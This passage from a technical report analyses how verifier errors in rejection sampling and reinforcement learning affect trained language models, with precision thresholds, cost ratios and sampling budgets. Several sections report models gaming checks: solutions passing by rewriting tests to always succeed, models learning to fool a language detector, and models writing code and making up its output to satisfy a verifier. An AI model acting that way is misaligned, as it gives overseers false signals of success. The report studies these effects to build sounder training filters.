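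Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned the original model on solutions from different stages of reinforcement learning, with separate runs for solutions the judge had marked sound and those it had marked flawed. Solutions from later stages generally produced better models, even when the judge had marked them flawed. The solutions marked flawed may have been useful because they contained good steps alongside their errors, or because some were sound and the judge had wrongly rejected them.

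Ding and colleagues concluded that flawed solutions, which reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, help a model while it can't yet produce sound ones and hold it back afterwards. A 32-billion-parameter judge marked 20% to 40% of right answers from three models as flawed, most often on problems that the model rarely solved. When they trained a seven-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on final answers, its accuracy rose but its flaw rate stayed near 30%. Treating flawed solutions as wrong slowed early progress but later gave higher accuracy on AIME 2024. Their final method gives a reward of 1 for a sound solution, 0 for a flawed one and −1 for a wrong answer.

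A developer could adapt this to rejection sampling by keeping a flawed solution only when its problem has no sound one, and replacing it if a later round produces a sound one. Ding and colleagues tested only reinforcement learning, so the benefit for a filter is uncertain. The developer can test it on a small scale by fine-tuning one copy of the model with these flawed solutions and another without them, then comparing the copies' accuracy and flaw rates.

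## What accepted errors do to the trained model

A developer who knows a filter's precision still has to decide whether that precision is high enough. In the earlier two-pool example, 92.3% of the responses kept from the easier pool were correct, but only 48.6% of those from the harder one. Whether either set is worth training on depends on how much a wrong example harms the model and how much a correct one helps it.

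### Fine-tuning on wrong solutions

Wrong solutions can still be useful training data. *Shape of Thought* (2025) compared fine-tuning on human-written solutions with fine-tuning on solutions from a language model. The model-written solutions could give higher accuracy even when their final answers were wrong. The paper's explanation is that these solutions resemble what the trained model would write itself, and that many contain correct steps. Paraphrasing the human solutions to resemble model output also raised scores, which supports the first part of the explanation.

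A filter, however, has to separate correct responses from wrong ones produced by the same model. *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning about reading-comprehension questions, then tested it on questions about fairness. The version trained only on reasoning that led to correct answers did best in every category, while the one trained only on reasoning that led to wrong answers did significantly worse. A filtered set contains a mixture of the two, so these results cover only the extremes.

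*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) paired wrong reasoning with correct final answers. Models trained on these pairs got final answers right about as often as models trained on correct reasoning, or more often, but their intermediate steps were worse. A developer who scores only final answers would miss this damage.

### Rare exploits that surface later

The experiment mentioned earlier, in which 1.2% of the fine-tuning data showed cheating, comes from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The task is to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives a solution file and a test file and can change both. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 187 of these passed by cheating, for example by rewriting the test to always succeed.

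After fine-tuning, the models almost never cheated. Cheating emerged during reinforcement learning, when passing the test earned the reward. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at cheating rates of 80% to 90%, although neither learned to cheat in reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, it hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the problems, the best result of any remedy they tried.

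Khalifa and colleagues also fixed the training set at 2,000 examples and varied the share that showed cheating. With 5%, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B levelled off at about 40% cheating. With 10% or 20%, it reached roughly 45% to 52%. Llama 3.2 3B reached about 80% in all three cases, although it had stayed below 20% after training on the original data. The 5% set contained 100 cheating examples, fewer than the 187 in the original data, so the share of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number.

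### A threshold from theory

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derive a precision threshold for a simplified case. A model assigns one of two labels to each input, a verifier filters the labels, and a new classifier trains on those that remain. In this report's symbols, with unlimited data the classifier becomes perfect if

1 − α < 1 / (1 + ε/t)

and learns the exact opposite of the true labels if the left-hand side is larger. The condition rearranges to (1 − α)ε < αt, which means that correct examples outnumber wrong ones in the kept set. The threshold is therefore a precision of one half, and the harder pool, at 48.6%, falls just short.

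The switch from perfect to useless is sudden only with unlimited data, and it happens at one half only with two labels, where all the wrong labels for an input are the same. With open-ended answers, a precision of 40% could be enough if the wrong answers are all different, because the correct answer would still be the most common, but not if the wrong answers all agree. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) found both patterns in responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. On some problems the model made rare and varied mistakes, while on others it gave nearly the same wrong answer each time. A training set with 95% precision can therefore still teach the wrong answer to some problems.

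Feng and colleagues also tested filtering on news summaries written by Llama 2 and on a linear algebra task. Training on unfiltered outputs produced models worse than the one that had generated the data, even when the researchers added more data. Training on outputs selected by an imperfect filter could produce models better than the one that had generated them. Selecting Llama 2's summaries with Llama 3, a stronger judge, gave worse results than selecting them with Llama 2 itself.

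*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) extends the theory to repeated rounds, using linear regression and a verifier that may be biased. Whether a round improves the model depends on the amount of synthetic data and on the verifier's bias and strictness. More data can average out random errors, but it can't remove a bias that all the accepted examples share.

### Random errors in reinforcement learning

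Most controlled experiments on verifier errors use reinforcement learning. Common methods draw a group of responses to each problem and compare each response's reward with the group average. With random errors, a correct response earns an average reward of t and a wrong one earns ε. Subtracting the group average leaves only the difference, t − ε, which is Youden's J again. Random errors therefore weaken the learning signal but don't reverse it as long as t is larger than ε.

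Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, after training with rewards reversed for 40% of the training questions. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed. In a coding experiment, reversing the verdicts on 10% of individual responses lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Another coding experiment compared two mixes of errors, each with a J of 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, against 20.8 with no errors.

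### Wrong labels from the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, started with reference answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced itself and that were presumed wrong. Earlier researchers had trained on the same data and reported MATH-500 accuracy within 5% of that from training on correct answers. But 16.4% of the answers were right. Removing these left 12,769 problems with wrong reference answers.

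Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. The wrong labels were easy to learn because the model already tended to give those answers. Its average reward was 149% higher than when it was trained on correct labels. The trained model also solved fewer problems than the untrained model when allowed several attempts.

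Real annotation errors had similar effects. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 database-query problems and trained five models on both versions. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original labels.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer and reported more tolerance of label errors. In most of its tests, training with up to 30% wrong labels gave about the same accuracy as training with correct ones. For Qwen, this held up to 70% on mathematics and science, but accuracy on graph problems was lower at 50%.

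### Errors the model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic verifier errors on the same task, adding and subtracting decimals. A systematic error depends on something in the problem or the response, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid it. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with an exact verifier and with versions altered to make specific errors.

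Random verifier errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format also mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid that format. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English caused only a delay, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to fool the language detector.

Systematic false positives did more damage. When the verifier accepted answers within a certain relative error, ε rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every response then earned the same reward, so the model stopped improving. In another test, the verifier accepted every response that contained a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for the exact verifier. The model added "Certainly" to a mostly correct solution, but when the word was "python", it wrote code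 and made up the output.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculate a pattern's "conditional advantage", which is the average of

(r* − μ) / σ

over the responses that contain the pattern. Here r* is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of r* among responses to the same problem. If 40% of responses are correct overall but only 10% of those with the pattern are, the conditional advantage is about −0.6. Rewarding a common pattern with a negative value caused collapse, while rewarding one with a positive value usually caused a plateau.

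Rare patterns with negative values tended to disappear during training, but a developer can't rely on this. Empty responses are never correct, yet they took over most of the collapsed runs in the earlier MATH experiment.

The initial false-positive rate poorly predicted how much the accepted errors would harm the trained model. Egashira and colleagues narrowed the tolerance so that the verifier accepted errors on only one side of the correct answer. This lowered the initial rate but led to a worse result, probably because the model learned to err consistently in that direction.

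### Why the results disagree less than they seem to

Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the disagreement to the type of error. Random errors don't consistently reward any particular mistake, while a wrong reference rewards the same mistake every time the model makes it.

The losses are also closer than the papers' conclusions suggest. Reversing 40% of rewards lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 by 3.8 points, and making half the labels wrong lowered the score of Zhu and Kang's model by about 3 points on the same benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B looks robust because it started at only 4.8%, whereas Zhu and Kang's result looks like damage because they compare it with training on correct labels. The models and training methods differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

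Some accepted errors have almost no effect on the trained model. Gupta and Joshi cite a coding experiment in which incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. The false positives didn't become more common over 800 training steps, which suggests the model never learned to exploit them.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) also distinguishes "active" wrong labels, which match answers the model can produce itself, from "inactive" ones, which don't. Only active labels add errors to a filtered set, as explained in the earlier discussion of wrong reference answers.

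### What applies to a filter

The table shows which reinforcement-learning results should still apply to filtering, where the model can't adapt to the verifier within a single pass. These are inferences, because none of the experiments compared the two methods directly.

| Result in reinforcement learning | One filtering pass | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong references teach the model its own mistakes | Applies | Applies, and the next batch may repeat them more often |
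| Random errors weaken learning but don't reverse it | Applies only partly, because accepted errors keep their full weight | Applies only partly |
| ε rises as the model learns a trigger | Doesn't apply | Can happen between rounds |
| The model learns to avoid formats that the verifier rejects | Doesn't apply during the pass | Applies, because the kept set contains only accepted formats |

The second row matters most when choosing a verifier. Reinforcement learning subtracts the average reward, but an ordinary filter gives every accepted response a weight of 1. Suppose 20% of responses are correct. A verifier with t = 0.90 and ε = 0.50 and one with t = 0.42 and ε = 0.02 both have J = 0.4. The first would produce a training set with 31% precision and the second would produce one with 84%, so J alone is not enough to choose between them.

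When Zhu and Kang used random integers as labels in reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained level. This result probably doesn't apply to filtering. In reinforcement learning, a response that matches a random label by luck earns a reward, which makes the correct responses in its group score below average. A filter would usually find no match and keep no responses for that problem.

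### Soft weights instead of a hard filter

A verifier that is too inaccurate to use as a filter may still provide useful evidence. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) trained models on problems without reference answers. Each model wrote 64 responses to each problem, and the answer with the most votes became the label. A small verifier turned each response into a Python program and checked whether the program's result matched the response's answer. Responses that passed received extra votes in choosing the label.

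The verifier's precision was 25% to 39%, and its recall was 41% to 59%. Even so, giving verified responses extra weight raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 3.6 to 5.0 points over an unweighted vote. Counting only verified responses was less reliable and could reduce accuracy.

Suppose 40 responses give the correct answer and 10 give a particular wrong answer, and the verifier accepts 4 of the 40 and 6 of the 10. A hard filter counts only the accepted responses, so the wrong answer wins by 6 votes to 4. If each accepted response instead counts as five votes and each rejected one as one vote, the correct answer wins by 56 to 34. This weighting lets the verifier's judgments decide close votes without overruling a large majority.

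Liao and colleagues used these weights only to choose the label, then gave each response a reward of 1 or 0, so their experiment doesn't show that weighting fine-tuning examples would help. The nearest equivalent for rejection sampling is to choose a label by weighted vote and keep the responses that agree with it. If the model usually makes the same mistake and the verifier misses it, this method will still select the wrong answer.

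*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) gives a teacher copy of the model the question and a filtered, self-generated solution, while the student sees only the question. The student learns to match the teacher's word probabilities instead of copying the solution, so its training target can differ from a wrong solution. The method raised Gemma 4 E2B's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, by 10.2 points, but that gain doesn't show how much wrong solutions still harm the student.

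### The cost ratio

A cost ratio c puts the harm and benefit of training examples on one scale:

c = loss from one wrong example / gain from one correct example

If losses and gains add up, a kept set improves the model when π > c(1 − π), or

π > c / (1 + c)

| Cost ratio (c) | Break-even precision |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |

Developers can apply the same rule to part of a set. In the earlier sampling example, 20% of the accepted responses to hard problems were wrong, so keeping all the accepted responses to those problems would help if c were below 4.

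Feng and colleagues' threshold of one half corresponds to c = 1, but a simple model of imitation gives a different value. Suppose fine-tuning moves the model's correct rate part of the way from α towards π. The change is then proportional to π − α = π(1 − α) − (1 − π)α, so c = α/(1 − α), which is about 0.05 when the model is right 5% of the time and 9 when it is right 90% of the time. By this measure, the harder pool is worth training on even at 48.6% precision. The two rules differ because Feng and colleagues' classifier always outputs the label that the evidence favours, while the imitating model gives each answer as often as it appeared in training.

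Zhu and Kang's results give a rough empirical range for c. They also trained a model with a reward for putting any answer in a box. If we treat that model as a neutral baseline, wrong labels lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 5.6 points where they had a clear effect, and correct labels raised it by 2.9 to 8.8 points. Dividing the extremes puts c between about 0.1 and 2. This range comes from one model in reinforcement learning and is too wide to set a threshold for a filter.

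### Estimating c with a small ablation

A developer can estimate c with an ablation, which compares training runs that differ in one respect. The developer fine-tunes the model separately on three training sets, then scores each version on new problems with trusted answers.

| Training set | Score |
|---|---|
| A: 500 correct responses | 44% |
| B: the same 500, plus 500 more correct responses | 50% |
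| C: the same 500, plus 500 errors that the verifier accepted | 41% |

The extra correct responses add 6 points and the errors subtract 3 points, so c = (A − C)/(B − A) = 0.5. All three runs should have the same number of training steps, or longer training could explain part of the difference.

The errors must be ones that the filter's own verifier accepted, since ordinary wrong responses may affect the model less. An audit of 300 responses won't supply enough of them. The developer can run the verifier on problems that also have a stricter check, such as more extensive tests, and collect the responses that the verifier accepts and the stricter check rejects. A person should inspect a sample of these, because some may be correct. If 16.4% were correct, as in the labels that Zhu and Kang inspected, a true c of 0.5 would appear as about 0.25.

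Random variation between runs is the main difficulty. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) repeated one rejection-sampling recipe with a second random seed, and accuracy on easy and medium problems changed from 60.1% to 55.7%. Rescoring the same model could change the result by about three points, depending on how the software grouped the problems. Using the same seeds and grouping for all three sets removes some of this variation.

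If each score has a standard deviation of 3 points and the runs are independent, five runs per set would give a 95% interval for c of roughly −0.3 to 1.3. The upper end corresponds to a break-even precision of 57%, so the easier pool, at 92.3%, would pass. Twenty runs per set would narrow the interval to about 0.1 to 0.9, or a break-even precision of 8% to 48%, and the harder pool would then only just pass.

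The size of the sets also affects c. In *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, adding more than 40% of the available examples brought little further gain. When extra correct examples barely improve the model, even a small loss from errors makes c very large. The developer should therefore repeat the comparison with sets close in size to the planned training set if the budget allows.

If reinforcement learning will follow fine-tuning, the ablation should include a short run of it before the final scoring. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, a test right after fine-tuning would have detected almost no cheating.

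## Setting the sampling budget from the precision estimate

The precision of a filtered set is an average over problems, and precision can vary widely between them, so a developer choosing the sampling budget N should apply the formula π = tα / (tα + (1 − α)ε) to each problem separately. The table does this for a verifier with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 2%.

| Correct rate (α) | Pass rate (p) | Precision (π) | Draws per accepted response |
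|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 97.8% | 2 |
| 20% | 19.6% | 92% | 5 |
| 5% | 6.4% | 70% | 16 |
| 1% | 2.9% | 31% | 35 |
| 0% | 2% | 0% | 50 |

The model can't solve the last problem at all, but 50 draws still yield one accepted response on average.

### How more draws change the kept set

Extra draws don't change the precision on a single problem, just as they don't change it for a whole pool. They can still lower the precision of the whole set, depending on what the filter keeps.

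Suppose a pool has 1,000 problems, and the model is right 50% of the time on 400 of them, 5% on another 300 and 1% on the last 300.

| Draws per problem | Problems with an accepted response | Precision, one response kept per problem | Precision, all accepted responses kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 212 | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| 4 | 469 | 89.0% | 92.6% |
| 16 | 708 | 79.7% | 92.6% |
| 64 | 949 | 71.5% | 92.6% |

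If the filter keeps every response it accepts, each problem's contribution grows in proportion to N and the mix stays the same. If it keeps only one per problem, most easy problems have theirs after a few draws, and further draws add only responses to hard problems. Of the about 240 responses added between 16 and 64 draws, only 47% are correct. Sampling each problem until its first accepted response shifts the mix in the same way.

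### Rao and colleagues' proposition and audit

Rao and colleagues turn this into a formal argument against large sampling budgets. They train models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of an accepted and a rejected response to the same problem. Their proposition concerns problems whose first accepted response arrives only at the Nth attempt, so that the observed pass rate is 1/N. From that rate they estimate the correct rate as

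α = max(0, (1/N − ε) / (1 − ε))

With ε at 2%, the estimated chance that the accepted response is wrong is 2% for N = 2, 14% for N = 8 and 31% for N = 16. At N = 50 the observed pass rate equals ε, so the estimate reaches 100%. The paper also proves that the expected chance of an error rises with N when α has a uniform prior.

The proof assumes a pass rate of 1/N, in addition to the perfect recall and constant ε mentioned earlier. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that without this condition, the chance of an error doesn't depend on N.

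The test of the prediction used up to eight responses per problem from Qwen3-8B, filtered by an answer matcher. Problems were grouped by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected response. Three mathematics PhDs checked 100 accepted responses from each group, one annotator per response, without knowing which group a response came from. Two judges checked 1,000 from each group.

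| Share of accepted responses found wrong | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The rise from 28% to 49% is too large to be chance, since the Wilson intervals (20% to 37% and 39% to 59%) don't overlap. The rise from 28% to 35% could be chance. The judges also found more errors in the harder groups, but far fewer than the experts did. Even if every response the DeepSeek judge flagged in the hardest group was wrong, the judge missed about half of the errors there.

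"Wrong" in this audit probably includes right answers with bad reasoning. The judges are prompted to fail a response for an unjustified jump or a lucky guess, even if the final answer is correct. Rao and colleagues don't say whether the experts followed the same instructions, but the size of the figures suggests they did. If the pass rates in the easiest and hardest groups were about 1/2 and 1/6 (assumed values), the experts' results would imply ε values of about 22% and 9%, respectively, both well above the 1.6% estimated earlier for a good matcher on final answers.

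The two values also differ, which contradicts the assumption of a constant ε. With ε fixed at 22%, the formula would predict that every accepted response in the hardest group was wrong. The audit therefore supports the direction the proposition predicts, but the formula isn't reliable for predicting how steep the rise will be.

### Training with more samples

Rao and colleagues also trained three models with different budgets, over four rounds of 40,000 questions each. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. Their method, PACE, draws two responses. If both fail, the model receives one failed attempt and the reference answer, and writes a corrected solution.

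| Training | Pairs (Llama) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.9% | 55.2% | 54.6% |
| N = 2 | 5,246 | 21.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| N = 4 | 9,692 | 21.1% | 57.5% | 56.5% |
| N = 8 | 13,224 | 20.6% | 57.3% | 56.9% |
| N = 16 | 16,241 | 20.7% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
| PACE | 6,197 | 22.2% | 57.5% | 57.6% |

Going from 2 to 16 draws lowered Llama's score by a point, raised Qwen3-4B's by about a point and hardly changed Qwen3-8B's. When every budget supplied exactly 5,000 pairs, Llama scored between 21.3% and 21.4% at all four values of N. The paper's table shows no decline at N = 16 in that test, although its text describes one. The clearest finding is that 16 draws took roughly five times as much processing as 2 for little or no gain.

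The next test replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0". The model matched the false answer in 28.1% of cases with 16 draws and 4.3% with two. The larger number of draws alone explains this difference. If the chance of at least one match in two draws is 4.3%, the same rate per draw gives a 29.6% chance in 16 draws.

However, using fewer draws did not prevent the trained model from getting worse. With two draws, Llama's accuracy fell from 20.0% after the first round to 12.7% after the fourth. With 16 draws it ended at 19.1%, and with PACE at 20.4%. Rao and colleagues attribute the poor result with two draws to a shortage of training pairs, but the corruption had removed only 11.8% of them, so the cause remains unclear.

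PACE also applies the regeneration check described earlier to its corrected solutions. Without this check, Llama's score fell from 22.2% to 21.0%. But PACE isn't a ready substitute for drawing more samples in rejection sampling. When Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the corrected solutions without the rejected ones, it scored 11.0%, well below its score before fine-tuning.

### The limit on resampling

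Stroebl and colleagues showed in 2024 that false positives limit the accuracy of repeated sampling on code. If a system resamples from a model until a program passes the tests, its accuracy can't exceed the precision of the tests on that model's programs. Several weaker models therefore couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited samples.

They then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong program a penalty, and measured the total reward for up to 200 attempts per task on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The best number of attempts was often below 10, even with no penalty for generating more. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number was at most 5 for all four models. Code Llama's errors rose more slowly with the number of attempts, so its best number was much higher when the penalty was small.

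A simple model in the paper's appendix explains why the optimal number of attempts is low. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and the rest are hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. A response accepted on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. Most tasks that reach a second attempt are hard, so precision drops to 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, sampling should stop after the second attempt.

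Stroebl and colleagues suggest that the same limit applies to training data from rejection sampling, but they didn't train any models to test this.

### Dividing compute between sampling and checking

For a single problem, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance that a randomly chosen accepted response is correct after N draws, counting a problem with no accepted response as a failure. In this report's symbols it is

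success = π × (1 − (1 − p)^N)

For the problem with a 5% correct rate, the success rate is 46% after 16 draws and 69% after 64, close to its ceiling of 70%.

Iyengar's method estimates these rates from a small labelled pilot and then chooses how many responses to draw, which models to use and how many times to check each response. On tasks outside the pilot, it came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

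Iyengar compared one randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine verdicts, and the vote helped on one benchmark but not the other. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 4.8 points at 64 draws. On MATH-500, it raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. Precision depends on t/ε, so it fell slightly. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers got past at least six of the eight judges, another case of the shared errors that Kohli found.

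Iyengar also found that ε on HumanEval rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, who reported fewer false positives from stronger models. But Stroebl and colleagues measured the false discovery rate, which can fall while ε rises because strong models write few wrong programs.

The budget also has to be divided among problems. If k attempts at a problem are already planned, and each succeeds with probability p, one more adds p(1 − p)^k to the chance of solving it, which is highest at p = 1/(k + 1). *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) concludes that hopeless problems should get few attempts or none, although at least 13 of 221 papers in a survey of allocation methods give the hardest problems the most. On the hardest workload, using a related model's past pass rates to direct the attempts raised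 the share of problems solved from 14% to 27%. Without such information, no method beat giving every unsolved problem the same number of attempts. The gain nearly vanished when the verifier accepted 5% of wrong responses.

In simulations in *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), false positives also helped a strategy that samples one problem until a response passes, because it moved on from hard problems sooner and correctly solved more of the others. A training filter would still keep the wrong responses that passed.

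### A rule for keeping or dropping a problem

The earlier break-even rule also applies to a single problem, which is worth keeping only if π > c/(1 + c), where c is the cost ratio. In odds, the condition is

(t/ε) × α/(1 − α) > c

Solving for α, and then converting to a pass rate, gives

α > cε / (t + cε)

p > (1 + c)tε / (t + cε)

The developer can compare the second threshold directly with the filter's log. The table uses the same verifier as before, with t = 0.9 and ε = 0.02.

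| Cost ratio (c) | Break-even precision | Lowest correct rate | Lowest pass rate | Passes needed in 32 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.2% | 3.9% | 2 |
| 4 | 80% | 8.2% | 9.2% | 3 |
| 9 | 90% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 6 |

For c = 4, the rule keeps the problem that the model solves half the time and drops those it solves 5% or 1% of the time. The threshold rises almost in proportion to ε. If ε were 5%, the developer would need 7 passes in 32.

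The minimum number of passes has to grow in proportion to N, so three passes in 32 draws correspond to 12 in 128. A developer who raises N to 128 but leaves the minimum at three will admit problems with a pass rate of just over 2%, which this verifier would produce even on a problem the model never solves.

### How noisy the count is

Thirty-two draws give only a rough estimate of a low pass rate. The table shows how often a problem gets at least three passes.

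| Correct rate | Precision | Chance of at least 3 passes in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 1% | 31% | 6% |
| 5% | 70% | 34% |
| 10% | 83% | 69% |
| 20% | 92% | 96% |

The rule wrongly keeps a third of the problems with a correct rate of 5% and wrongly drops almost a third of those with a correct rate of 10%. With 128 draws and a minimum of 12 passes, it would keep only 12% of the first group, but it would require four times as much sampling.

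A count near the threshold can also mislead because it doesn't account for the mix of problems in the pool. For a problem with three passes in 32, the estimated precision is 80%. But in the invented pool of 1,000 problems, nearly all the problems with exactly three passes have a correct rate of 5% or 1% and reached three by luck, and the precision of their accepted responses is 62%. Iyengar handles this by fitting a distribution of correct rates to the whole pilot and combining it with each problem's count, which pulls estimates based on extreme counts towards what is typical for the pool.

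Variation in ε between problems causes a different error. When Iyengar used the public tests of CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, ε was zero for most tasks and high for a few. Suppose ε is zero on nine problems in ten and 20% on the tenth, for an average of 2%. If the model can't solve a problem where ε is 20%, that problem still has a 97% chance of getting at least three passes in 32. On the other nine, every accepted response is correct, so the rule can only discard good data. The rule also fails when a reference answer is wrong and the model often reproduces it, because those responses all pass. A minimum number of passes works best when false positives are scattered across problems, and the developer can check whether they are by labelling several accepted responses per problem.

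The rule also removes hard problems, which may be the ones the developer most wants the model to learn. The 34 hard problems in Chaudhry's experiment averaged 17.5 kept responses from 192 draws, a rate of 9.1%. The threshold for c = 4 is almost exactly that rate, so it could remove many of these problems. Chaudhry's matcher compares integers exactly, so its ε is probably well below 2% and the right threshold much lower. A correct solution to a rarely solved problem may also teach the model more than another solution to an easy one, which would lower c for hard problems and justify a looser rule.

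### Comparing the remedies

The next table shows the results of applying several filters to the invented pool. The second check is a judge that reviews only responses to problems with a pass rate below 20%. It accepts 80% of the correct responses it sees and 30% of the wrong ones (these rates are also invented). All rows but the last use 32 draws per problem.

| Filter | Kept | Precision | Wrong responses kept | Correct responses to the 600 harder problems |
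|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything accepted | 6,779 | 92.6% | 500 | 518 |
| Cap of 4 per problem | 2,469 | 83.8% | 401 | 503 |
| Cap of 4, at least 3 passes | 2,008 | 91.0% | 180 | 263 |
| Cap of 4, second check | 2,112 | 93.2% | 145 | 403 |
| Cap of 4, at least 2 passes, second check | 2,010 | 94.3% | 114 | 330 |
| Cap of 4, only 8 draws | 1,534 | 92.1% | 122 | 130 |

A cap lowers precision because most of the responses it removes are correct answers to easy problems. Developers use a cap for variety, and it also limits how often one wrong reference answer can appear in the training set. But a filter with a cap needs another safeguard against rare false positives.

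Cutting the draws to eight works about as well as requiring at least three passes and uses a quarter of the compute, the least of any defence. However, it loses about three-quarters of the correct responses to harder problems. It is a sensible choice when those problems matter little, or when the developer can't afford the labels needed to measure ε.

The second check keeps more correct responses to hard problems than a minimum of three passes and lets through fewer errors. It also adds little to the cost of generation. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, study a system that scores every response cheaply and sends only the promising ones to an expensive verifier. The cost per success is

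(generation cost + share sent on × checking cost) / share that succeeds

On the problem with a correct rate of 5%, the first verifier passes 6.4% of responses to the expensive verifier. If each of those checks costs as much as a draw, checking adds only 6.4% to the cost of each draw. Dughmi and colleagues assume the expensive verifier is always right, so the formula covers cost but not the remaining errors.

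Those errors depend on how well the judge does on responses that the first verifier has accepted. *Odds Law* (2026) applies the odds form of the precision formula to a chain of checks, and concludes that a fixed budget is best spent by equalising the gain in log-odds per unit of budget across stages. The judge in the table multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or 2.7. If it accepted half of the wrong responses instead of 30%, it would multiply them by 1.6. After a minimum of two passes and this weaker check, precision on the harder problems would fall from 81% to 71%, and at c = 4 the developer should drop those problems. The weaker figure is realistic, since the better judge in the audit by Rao and colleagues missed at least half of the errors in the hardest group.

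When the two verifiers disagree, rejecting the response is usually right. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which most samples that verifiers disagreed on were incorrect.

### One budget for labels, checks and generation

Suppose the developer has 45,000 units to spend on the same 1,000 problems. A generated response and a judge's check cost one unit each, and a human label costs 50 (invented prices). The cost ratio is 4.

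| Step | Amount | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot draws | 8 per problem | 8,000 |
| Human labels on the pilot | 300 | 15,000 |
| Further draws | Up to 24 more per problem, stopping at 4 passes | 14,700 |
| Second checks | About 250 labelled responses and 640 rare passes | 900 |
| Human labels on the finished set | 120 | 6,000 |
| Total | | 44,600 |

The developer labels responses early because every later choice depends on the labels. After the pilot, about 173 problems would have exactly one accepted response, and 39% of those responses would be wrong. Using 150 of the 300 labels on these responses would yield about 59 accepted errors, enough to measure the judge's false-positive rate with a standard error of 6 percentage points. The developer uses another 100 labels on other accepted responses and 50 on rejected ones. After weighting, these labels would give an estimate of 2% for the first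 verifier's ε, with a standard error of about half a percentage point. Within that margin, the lowest acceptable pass rate is between 7% and 11%.

Stopping at four passes saves about 9,300 draws compared with drawing 32 for every problem, and nearly all of the savings come from easy problems. Iyengar found a similar benefit on CodeContests, where stopping at the first accepted program matched the success of a fixed plan on a budget 5% to 25% smaller. Moving the savings to unsolved tasks then raised success by 0.56 points.

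Next, the developer drops every problem that has only one pass after all its draws. The judge then reviews the accepted responses to the remaining problems with pass rates below 20%. The resulting set would contain about 2,000 responses with a precision of 94%. Spending the whole budget on 45 draws per problem with a cap of four would instead have given a set of about 2,770 responses with a precision of 81%, barely above break-even, and the developer would have had no labels to measure that precision.

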